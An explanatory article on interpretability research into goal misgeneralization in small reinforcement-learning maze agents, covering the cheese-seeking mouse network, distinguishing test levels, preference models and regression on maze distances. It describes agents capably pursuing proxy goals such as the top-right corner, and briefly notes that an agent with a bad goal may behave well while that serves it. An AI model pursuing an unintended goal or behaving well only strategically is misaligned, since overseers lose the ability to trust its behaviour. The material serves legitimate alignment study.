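# Mechanistic interpretability of goal-directed behaviour in small reinforcement-learning networks

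## The networks, the mazes and what is meant by a goal

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look at the numbers the network produces between input and output and try to work out what each part contributes. Much of this work concerns language models. A smaller branch studies networks that learned by trial and error to play a game or cross a maze. Its central question is what inside such a network corresponds to the goal it appears to pursue.

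The main example is a network that steers a cartoon mouse through a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was in or near the top-right corner of every training maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it. In other mazes it passes the turning that leads to the cheese and navigates competently to the top-right corner, where there is no reward. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later examined the network's internals to find out what causes each behaviour.

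### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Training changes the agent to increase its total reward over an episode. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and a policy network is a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each available action. The maze networks also output a value estimate, or "critic", which predicts how much reward is still to come. If an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, it has a positive advantage and training makes it more probable; if it leads to less, training makes it less probable.

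Langosco and colleagues used a standard method of this type, proximal policy optimization (PPO). It runs the current policy in many copies of the game for a short stretch (256 steps in their case), estimates an advantage for every action taken, adjusts the network's weights on that batch of experience, and starts again with the adjusted policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed the adjustment so that no single batch pulls the policy too far. Write r for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A for the action's advantage. PPO then maximizes the average of

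min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r within the stated limits. Langosco and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Suppose an action had probability 0.30 and turned out better than predicted. Raising its probability to 0.36 improves the objective, and raising it further adds nothing.

Reward therefore affects the network only through these adjustments. After training, the network steers the mouse without receiving any reward, and the method does not require the weights to contain a description of what used to earn it. The network still produces a value estimate, but only the policy output determines the moves, and in another game Langosco and colleagues found that the two outputs favoured different places.

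### Fifteen networks with one reward

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of sixteen games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built to stop agents from succeeding by memorising levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). An algorithm generates each level, so researchers can train agents on some levels and test them on others. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfitted badly to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels before their scores on unseen levels caught up with their training scores.

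Each maze sits in a grid of 25×25 squares, with padding filling the rest of the grid if the maze is smaller. The maze has no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two open squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. The mouse has 500 steps to reach the cheese, according to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022). At every step the network receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze, the mouse and the cheese.

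In the original game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues restricted its position to a different degree for each of fifteen networks, numbered n = 1 to n = 15. For network n, the game put the cheese on a random open square within the top-right n×n squares of the maze. Everything else stayed the same: 100,000 generated levels, 200 million training steps, and a reward of +10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. The training method discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese reached after 100 steps is worth about nine tenths as much as cheese reached immediately.

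Mini and colleagues mainly studied the n = 5 network. When n = 1, going to the cheese and going to the corner are the same behaviour in every training maze, so reward cannot favour one over the other. When n = 5, the two nearly coincide, but a policy that went straight to the corner square would miss the cheese in some mazes. Training can therefore reinforce responding to the cheese itself, but only to cheese in a small part of the maze. No training maze had cheese at the far end, so training did not determine how the network should respond to it there.

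### One forward pass

A forward pass is the computation that turns one image into one set of action probabilities. In these networks, most of that computation happens in convolutional layers.

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids laid out like the picture and outputs another stack. The first layer's input has three grids, which hold the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. To compute one number in an output grid, the layer takes the small patch of input around the same position, multiplies every number in the patch by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant. It uses the same weights at every position in the grid. For instance, weights that were positive for red and green and negative for blue would give large numbers wherever the picture is yellow, and if the cheese moved to the left, the large numbers would move left too. Each output grid is called a channel,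 and each number in it is an activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes new activations for every image.

Three further operations complete the picture.

- A ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without some such step, any stack of convolutions would amount to one big weighted sum.
- Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, which leaves a coarser grid.
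- A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). Here f consists of two convolutions, each with a ReLU before it. Information can pass through such a block unchanged while f adds corrections to it.

Langosco and colleagues used the IMPALA architecture without its memory components. The network has three large blocks and about 3.5 million weights. Each large block starts with a convolution and a max-pooling step that halves the width and height of the grid, followed by two residual blocks of two convolutions each, for a total of fifteen convolutional layers across the network. The grid shrinks from 64×64 to 32×32, then 16×16, then 8×8. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network at a point after the eighth convolution, where it has 128 channels of 16×16, or 32,768 activations. Each activation covers a little more than one and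 a half maze squares in each direction, so activations and squares do not correspond one to one. Eleven of these channels track the position of the cheese.

The last block feeds into dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. These layers produce the value estimate and fifteen action scores, z, which the network turns into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(zₐ) divided by the sum of all the exp(z). The network has fifteen action scores because all Procgen games share one set of controls. The team's earlier post of March 2023, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, explains how these outputs reduce to five actions. Two of the moves combine three outputs each, the other two moves have one output each, and the remaining seven outputs all mean doing nothing.

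Two features of this design matter for any account of the network's goals. The first is that convolutions pass information only between neighbouring positions. As the post points out, a piece of cheese in the top-left corner of the image can have affected only part of the 16×16 grid by the halfway point, and nothing links all parts of the picture at once until the dense layers. The other is that the network has no memory. It receives one image at a time and carries nothing over to the next, so if the mouse follows a winding corridor for thirty steps, the network has worked out the direction thirty times from thirty separate pictures. It cannot form an intention at the start and hold on to it. (The network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the second main example, does carry activations from step to step.)

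### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for the reward the designers trained the agent to maximize, and "behavioural objective" for the reward it appears to maximize in new situations. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize something other than the intended objective. This other goal is called a proxy goal. Pursuing it earns the same reward as pursuing the intended goal in training, or nearly the same, but the two goals differ elsewhere. In the mazes, the obvious candidate for a proxy goal is reaching the top-right corner.

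The word "capably" separates goal misgeneralization from ordinary failure, in which the agent gets stuck or moves at random. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo and colleagues (2022) explain why the distinction matters. If an agent plans with a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding, improving its model of the world will help with ordinary failures. But if its model of reward is wrong, the same improvement makes it better at reaching the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward the designers wrote. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that it can happen even when the specification is correct. The specification was correct in the mazes, where the designers wanted the mouse to reach the cheese and rewarded exactly that.

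Langosco and colleagues make "capably" precise by comparing two explanations of a path τ that the agent has taken. The first treats the agent as optimizing an unknown reward and averages the probability of τ over possible rewards to give p_agt(τ). The second treats the agent as a "device", a fixed rule that optimizes nothing, and averages over possible rules to give p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). They concede that useful starting probabilities over rewards are hard to choose and that the sums soon become intractable, so the formula works in a small grid world but elsewhere mostly just describes what one is trying to judge.

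### Goals without a stored reward

In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the reward function represents the agent's goal, as Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. This definition works for describing the task, but it does not help in defining a goal for the trained maze network, which receives no reward and sometimes does not go to the cheese.

On an alternative view, held by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure. In its example, cheese lies to a mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese, adjusted for how reliably it moves towards it, predicts its moves with an average log-probability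 of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½, about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, measures how goal-directed the mouse is with respect to the cheese. A mouse that moved at random would score zero. One that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, as would one that always fled it, because the measure captures how strongly the cheese's position determines the mouse's move, whether towards the cheese or away from it.

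Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They observe that if there is no cheese in the grid, wandering about is as good a way of pursuing it as any other. Behaviour in one grid also fits several goals, such as reaching this piece of cheese, reaching any cheese or ending hunger, and these can be divided ever more finely. They conclude that a score of goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. This seems right, but it is a limited problem in the mazes, where researchers can list the rival outcomes and specify the mazes in which they compare them. Their conclusions about goals then hold relative to that list and those mazes.

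A workable definition for the maze networks is that an outcome is a goal, over a given range of mazes, to the extent that we predict the network's moves better by assuming they serve that outcome than by assuming they are random or serve a different one. This must remain true when reaching the outcome requires a different route, which excludes fixed routines. Abel and Ho mention a classic test with rats, in which experimenters move the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops going to the old place shows evidence of a goal, while one that keeps going there may be acting from habit. By that test, the network's trips to the corner look like habit. But they are not a memorized series of turns, because the mazes are new and each needs its own route. Under the definition, the corner and the cheese can therefore both be goals, and how strongly each influences the network's moves may vary with the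 maze.

### Three questions about one network

Talk of a network's goal tends to run together three questions that need different evidence.

1. Which outcomes does the network tend to reach? Watching it in well-chosen mazes can answer this.
2. What does it represent? That is, which facts about the maze can one find in its activations?
3. How does it compute its choice of action from those facts?

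Knowing about a network's behaviour, representations or computation does not settle questions about the other two. Two networks could reach the cheese equally often by different computations, and a network could carry the position of the cheese in its activations without using it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that behaviour can mislead in both directions, because an agent that fails to reach something may lack the ability, and one with a bad goal may behave well for as long as that serves it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, point out that earlier studies of mazes, Othello and chess found representations in the networks but did not analyse the algorithm the networks had learned.

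These questions are easy to confuse, as an exchange under the March 2023 post shows. A reader asked why the team described a channel that follows the cheese as part of a "cheese-seeking motivation", when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. One reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for all the computation that draws the mouse to a target, including the channel, and that each piece taken alone will look like plain arithmetic. On that view, the second question can be fully answered for a channel while the third remains open.

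Small networks in fully visible worlds make all three questions easier to answer. Arghal and colleagues, who placed a language model in a grid world, note that when the agent can observe everything, standard algorithms can find the best policy to compare with the agent's, and memory, uncertainty and exploration do not complicate the interpretation. The maze network also has no memory, so its behaviour in a given maze depends only on where the mouse stands. Because the grid has at most 625 squares, researchers can put the mouse on every open square in turn and obtain the complete policy for that maze.

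Training is also quick enough to repeat, taking roughly 30 hours on a single graphics processor for each of Langosco and colleagues' networks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used even smaller mazes of 8×8 squares and trained 298 agents on different sequences of target objects. They defined an agent's preference between two objects as how often it reached each one first in 100 episodes.

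## Choosing tests that separate one possible goal from another

When the cheese sits in the corner of every training maze, even a high score averaged over many of those mazes doesn't show whether the network is steering the mouse toward the cheese or toward the corner. To find out, researchers have to put the mouse in a maze where reaching the cheese and reaching the corner require different moves.

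### Distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines which levels distinguish an intended goal from a proxy goal, with each goal written as a reward function. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible intended return by more than a chosen amount C. The definition deliberately considers only policies that are optimal for the proxy, because a non-distinguishing level provides no training signal against pursuing the proxy, whereas a distinguishing level lowers the reward of at least some policies that do so.

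Because the Procgen mazes have no loops, moving the cheese out of the corner separates the two goals only if the path to the cheese branches off from the path to the corner. If the cheese instead lies on the route to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner runs into it and the episode ends. The square where the paths split is called the decision square. Both goals require the same moves up to that square, so the mouse's choice there provides most of the evidence about its goal.

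A few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1 percent of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that gets only that close to the optimum may produce such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training misses the optimum, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy in every level. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Which policy the network learns depends on which is easier to learn.

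### The coin, the corner and the keys

Langosco and colleagues had already run tests of this kind in several modified Procgen games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin, which in training was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

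An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the study also included a baseline for how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agents reached the end without the coin somewhat less often than that baseline implies. This suggests that the coin influenced them a little, although deaths on the way would also lower the figure. When just 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins, agents skipped the coin much less often.

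The description "reach the end of the level" was still ambiguous, because the agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by making the wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the network's value estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. A test level can only separate goals that its designer has thought of, and separating these two versions of the same proxy required another kind of level.

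In the mazes, the network trained with n = 1 ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the top-right corner. As n grew, the networks earned more reward in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the training region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since for larger n the corner is an imperfect guide to the cheese. The discount may explain part of it. A policy that goes to the top-right region and only then looks for cheese finds all the cheese in the training mazes. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, ten wasted steps reduce its reward by about 1 percent, so training only weakly favours taking the cheese into account earlier.

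The keys-and-chests game tests another kind of proxy, a means that the agent pursues for its own sake. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opened chests earn reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test reversed this ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

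### Colour or shape

In another maze test, colour appeared to matter more to these agents than shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Over 102 trials, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) followed this up with more than 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Shrinking the picture to the network's 64×64 input made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. To remove this difference, they redrew the objects in pure colours and used 5×5 mazes without dead ends. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When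 the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem.

The likely reason is that the network receives colour as separate red, green and blue input grids. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either bright grid. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red grid cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both objects and may well pick the line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line on black, the agents split roughly evenly. Their preference between these lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The apparent colour preference therefore depended largely on which input grid an agent happened to rely on, which could change with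 the seed.

Some agents did not fit this account. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A test on one trained network is therefore only weak evidence about what the same training would produce again.

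### A wrong goal or plain incompetence

A mouse that fails to reach the cheese in a distinguishing level may be pursuing the corner or may be lost. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used episode length to check whether their agents were lost. Their trained agents took 4 steps on average to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. They also found that an agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80 percent of episodes as a full preference for it.

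A more direct check is to measure how much reward the agent would have earned if the proxy had been the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in mazes on a 13×13 grid with randomly placed walls. The cheese was in the top-left corner in most training levels, but could be anywhere in a share α of levels. After training, they tested each network on levels that distinguish the two goals, scoring +1 for reaching the cheese and, separately, +1 for first reaching the corner. The corner reward was not used in training. A network that couldn't find its way would earn little of either reward, while one with the wrong goal would earn little cheese reward but much corner reward.

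The networks showed the second pattern. As α fell and they missed more of the cheese, they earned more of the corner reward. They also did well on non-distinguishing levels throughout, so they had not lost the ability to cross a maze. Some of the test levels had no route to the cheese, so even a perfect network would not score 1. The fair comparison is with networks trained only on the same kind of levels as the test.

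Proxy return is harder to define for keys and chests, because collecting keys is partly the right thing to do. The measure used was the average number of keys the mouse carried. The distinguishing levels had only three chests, so carrying more than three keys served no purpose. This game also produced an ordinary failure, in which networks trained only on levels with many keys did poorly when keys were scarce.

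High proxy return does not prove that the proxy is exactly right. A mouse that moved up and left whenever it could might also collect the corner reward in many mazes, just as "move right" and "go to the wall" coincided in CoinRun. Varying one thing at a time helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and starting square of one maze fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and mapped where each network found it. Some otherwise robust networks failed to get the cheese when it was in particular positions.

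They mainly wanted to train networks that avoid the wrong goal. Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the policy's return. A policy that heads for the corner has high regret in levels that distinguish the corner from the intended goal, so a procedure that keeps choosing high-regret levels will train the policy on them. They prove that, in the ideal case where training minimizes the worst regret over all levels to within ε, the policy's return is within ε of the best possible return on any mix of those levels.

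Training on a fixed mix of levels produced goal misgeneralization until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the mix in the corner and keys-and-chests tasks, and about 1 percent in a task with cheese and a dish. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods avoided misgeneralization with 1 percent. They failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough, and in the keys-and-chests task one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return poorly. The methods also require designers to be able to generate distinguishing levels and reward the right behaviour in them.

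### Choices among 276 pairs of objects

The tests so far compare an intended goal with one or two suspected alternatives. Brown and Young instead measured each agent's choices over a range of objects, most of which it had never seen in training. Each square of their small mazes was a wall with probability 0.2. The agent received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

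The twelve training objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all, which they used for their main analysis of preferences. For the modelling, they added agents that had trained with an unrewarded "distractor" object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. The tests added one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects, and every agent faced all 276 possible pairs.

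They asked first whether an agent's choices hang together. Give every object a score s, and suppose that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

If two objects have equal scores, the agent should pick each one 50 percent of the time. If one object scores 1 point higher, the agent should pick it 73 percent of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88 percent. So an agent that picks a cross over a ring 73 percent of the time, and a ring over a diamond 73 percent of the time, should pick the cross over the diamond 88 percent of the time. An agent could easily violate this. If it usually chose the diamond over the cross, no set of scores would fit all three choices.

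Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding those in which the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Each object in a held-out pair also appears in many of the fitted pairs, so this tests whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. It does not show that the scores can predict choices about an object absent from the fitted pairs.

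Coherent preferences are a real finding, because nothing in training rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. However, although 24 numbers can summarize 276 sets of choices fairly well, this does not show that the network computes those numbers, compares them or plans how to get the object with the highest one. An agent that always moved towards whatever was brightest in the green input grid would have perfectly coherent preferences, ranked by brightness. The scores also do not identify a single underlying reward, since different rewards can lead to the same choices.

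### What the preferences depend on

To see which features mattered, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or shape. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the relative influence of shape and colour varied with the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had a much weaker preference for diamonds.

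This result is the opposite of what the yellow gem experiment seemed to show, but the two experiments used different networks and different ways of drawing objects. In Brown and Young's mazes, red, green and blue each occupy one input grid, while yellow occupies two. Treating either result as a general fact about what such networks prefer would be rash.

Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross favoured blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. When the two training objects shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the preference for the new feature grew less than it otherwise would have. For instance, an agent that had already learned to go to a red object of another shape acquired only a weak preference for crosses when it trained on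 a red cross. This makes sense if the agent already reaches the cross because it is red, which leaves little for training to correct. The order of training could therefore change the final preferences considerably when the objects shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the objects had no feature in common.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

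The model represents an object as a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for the two features the object has and a 0 for the rest. The object's value is v = φ·Sw, where S is a 10×10 matrix that all the agents share. With one object in the maze, the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability p = exp(v)/(1 + exp(v)). With two objects, the model compares their values with each other and with a value of zero for reaching neither.

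To simulate training on a goal object, the model adjusts w in 100 small steps so as to increase

J = p + τ·h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The first term grows as the agent reaches the goal more often. The second, an entropy term, is largest at p = ½ and keeps p from reaching 1. The two balance when v = 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ was 0.698, which puts the balance at v = 1.43, or an 81 percent chance of reaching the goal. For a second stage of training, the simulation starts from the final w of the first stage. An outer loop fits 57 numbers, consisting of S, τ and a common starting value for w, to make the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible.

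The matrix S determines how training on one object affects the others. Each step moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, so another object φ′ gains value in proportion to its overlap with the goal, φ′·SSᵀφ. In the fitted model, a red cross has an overlap of 12.57 with itself, 7.87 with a blue cross and 3.66 with a red diamond. Suppose w starts at zero and the model trains on the red cross until its value is 1.43. The blue cross then has a value of 1.43 × 7.87/12.57 = 0.90, and the red diamond has 0.42. The gap is 0.48, so when the agent reaches one of those two objects, the predicted probability that it is the blue cross is about 62 percent.

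The same arithmetic explains the weak preference for crosses. If the model trains on a red diamond first, the red cross already has a value of about 0.60 before its own training begins. The second stage has to add only 0.83 instead of 1.43, so it raises the value of the cross shape less. Brown and Young note that this resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal that can already predict a reward from one cue learns little about a second cue.

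Brown and Young measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed probabilities agree. The average error was 0.151, against 0.368 for a guess that gives equal probability to reaching one object, the other, or neither. No model that adds up separate values for colour and shape could get below 0.125 on these data. The error rose only to 0.153 on training histories left out of the fitting. A version that considered only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, which confirms that earlier stages matter. The model predicted the preferred object in 87.71 percent of pairs that were not near-ties, but in only 79.03 percent when Brown and Young ignored the episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

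A version that treated both training stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153. Either the order of the stages explains little of the overall variation in preferences, or the model does not capture its effects properly. Brown and Young also used one network design, one training algorithm and at most two stages. They trained each agent with a single seed. Given how much seeds mattered in the experiments with lines and gems, the averages over many training histories are more trustworthy than the comparisons between individual agents. The ten numbers in w summarise behaviour. The fitting uses only the agents' training histories and choices, and does not link those numbers to activations inside the network.

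## Measuring regularities in the maze network's choices

The network trained with n = 5 goes to the cheese in some distinguishing levels but not in others, although the cheese looks the same in all of them. Mini and colleagues asked whether features of the maze predict the network's choice. If a few features predict most of the choices, any account of the network's internals has to explain why those features matter.

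### Arrows over the whole maze

To find such features, Mini and colleagues computed the network's complete policy for a maze and drew its probabilities on each open square as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is P(right) − P(left) and its vertical part is P(up) − P(down). If the network gives moving right a probability of 0.80 and each of the other four actions 0.05, the arrow points right with length 0.75. Watching the mouse run is a poor way to find these features because the game samples each move from the network's probabilities, so two runs in the same maze can end differently, and each run covers only the squares the mouse crosses.

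An arrow shows only part of the policy, because five probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in four independent ways and the arrow records only two. An arrow of length zero may mean that the mouse will almost certainly stay put, or that it is equally likely to go left or right. That difference is important at a decision square, so arrow plots are better for spotting patterns than for measuring them.

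The plots quickly showed Mini and colleagues that some of their ideas about the network's tendencies were wrong. In one maze, the mouse heads for the top-right corner even from three squares above the cheese. The researchers chose the published mazes partly because they were interesting, and they warn that the selection is unrepresentative because the network reaches the cheese in many test mazes.

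Mini and colleagues had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal. In some mazes the mouse went to neither and settled well short of the corner, and they dismissed these cases as exceptions, which they later admitted was a mistake. They still think the network has some kind of top-right goal, but they no longer think that "get the cheese" and "go to the top-right region" together account for all of its behaviour.

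A later study, *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), drew arrows for the same network in mazes with no inner walls. Without cheese, the arrows pointed to the top right only near the edges and corners, and had no clear direction in the middle. Wherever cheese was added, it changed the arrows nearby and left distant ones almost unchanged. This is evidence against a simple goal of reaching the corner, which should make the arrows point there from everywhere. However, an open room looks nothing like the training mazes, so the arrows in the middle may lack a clear direction only because the room is unfamiliar.

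### Predictions written down in advance

After studying a few dozen plots, people can easily convince themselves that they expected the pattern all along. To guard against this, the team members each recorded predictions throughout the project. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Alexander Turner, who supervised the work and posts as TurnTrout, invited readers to do the same before the results came out. Shard theory is the idea that training gives an agent several separate influences on its decisions, each active in certain situations. Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, because readers otherwise mostly hear about methods that worked.

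The questionnaire listed ten distances in the maze. For each one, readers gave a probability that the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when that distance was shorter and the others were held fixed. An eleventh item covered a possible artefact. Even if the length of the path to the cheese had no effect on the network's choices, a mouse whose moves are sampled at random would have more chances to go wrong on a long path. If each step were right 99 percent of the time, the probability of making every step correctly would be 95 percent over 5 steps and 74 percent over 30. A mouse that takes a wrong step can turn back, so the real effect should be smaller.

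One reader, who said they had already talked to the team about the results, predicted that the mouse would go to the cheese when the cheese was within about five squares and otherwise head for the top right. They expected straight-line distance to matter, but not distance through the maze. Another reader also expected a threshold distance, and thought the size of the maze would matter. Both were right that nearby cheese attracts the mouse more. The first reader was wrong about distance through the maze, which mattered more reliably than straight-line distance.

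These records are limited as evidence because the questionnaire appeared after the team had finished its first round of experiments, so its list of distances was not fixed before anyone had seen the data. One hypothesis has a better claim to having been fixed in advance. Before the project started, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters once path length is taken into account. This was the only behavioural experiment Turner proposed at that point.

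### From impressions to distances

Videos of the mouse gave Mini and colleagues the impression that three things mattered: how close the decision square is to the cheese, how close the decision square is to the top right, and how close the cheese is to the top right. Closeness can be measured in a straight line or in steps along the only path, and "the top right" can mean one square or the 5×5 region where cheese appeared in training. The combinations give the ten distances. The team added an eleventh variable, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the whole grid, which the network could in principle compute without determining where the particular maze ends.

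The straight-line distance to the cheese can differ a lot from the number of steps needed to reach it, since cheese on the other side of a wall may be one or two squares away but take thirty steps to reach. Only the number of steps affects the discounted reward, so an agent that had learned to maximize that reward would have no use for the straight-line distance.

Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 maze seeds at random from a range of a million and ran the mouse once in each maze. They discarded mazes without a decision square, where the mouse never has to choose. They also discarded mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, because they wanted to test behaviour outside the training conditions. This left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so a useful feature has to give more accurate predictions than always predicting "cheese" would.

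The team recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese and grouped all other endings together, including runs in which the mouse stopped short of the corner. They analysed the network's choices this way even though they had found that it does more than choose between two destinations. The results can show what makes the mouse reach the cheese, but not where it goes when it doesn't.

### One distance at a time

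The team used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))).

This is the same S-shaped curve that Brown and Young used to turn a gap between two scores into a choice. The x's are distances, and the b's are coefficients estimated by fitting the model. A negative b means that a longer distance lowers the predicted probability of reaching the cheese. Mini and colleagues also applied an ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients and tends to set those of redundant variables to exactly zero. They fitted each model on 80 percent of the mazes and measured its accuracy on the remaining 20 percent.

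Used alone, six of the eleven variables were more accurate than the baseline of always guessing "cheese". All six are distances from the cheese to something else, and all had negative coefficients. The four distances from the decision square to the top right were slightly less accurate than the baseline, at about 71 percent, and so was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner. The table shows the six successful distances and results from the larger models.

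| Distance | Accuracy alone | Variance inflation factor | Coefficient in six-variable model | Coefficient in three-variable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right 5×5 region, straight line | 77.5% | 107.52 | 0.282 | – |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | 107.96 | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% | 5.16 | 0.523 or −0.523 | −0.516 |
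| Cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% | 5.43 | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Cheese to top-right 5×5 region, steps | 73.5% | 8.01 | −0.003 | – |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 73.2% | 7.88 | 1.142 | – |

The single distance that best predicts the mouse's choice is the distance from the cheese to the top right of the maze, where the cheese was during training. This distance doesn't depend on the mouse's position. Mini and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour on its way to the top right to get the cheese. In the other, the cheese is two squares off the route but farther from the top right, and the mouse doesn't go to it.

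### Several distances at once

These single-variable results can't show which distances influence the network, because the distances are correlated. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps between them. Even if only the number of steps influenced the network, the straight-line distance would predict the outcome fairly well.

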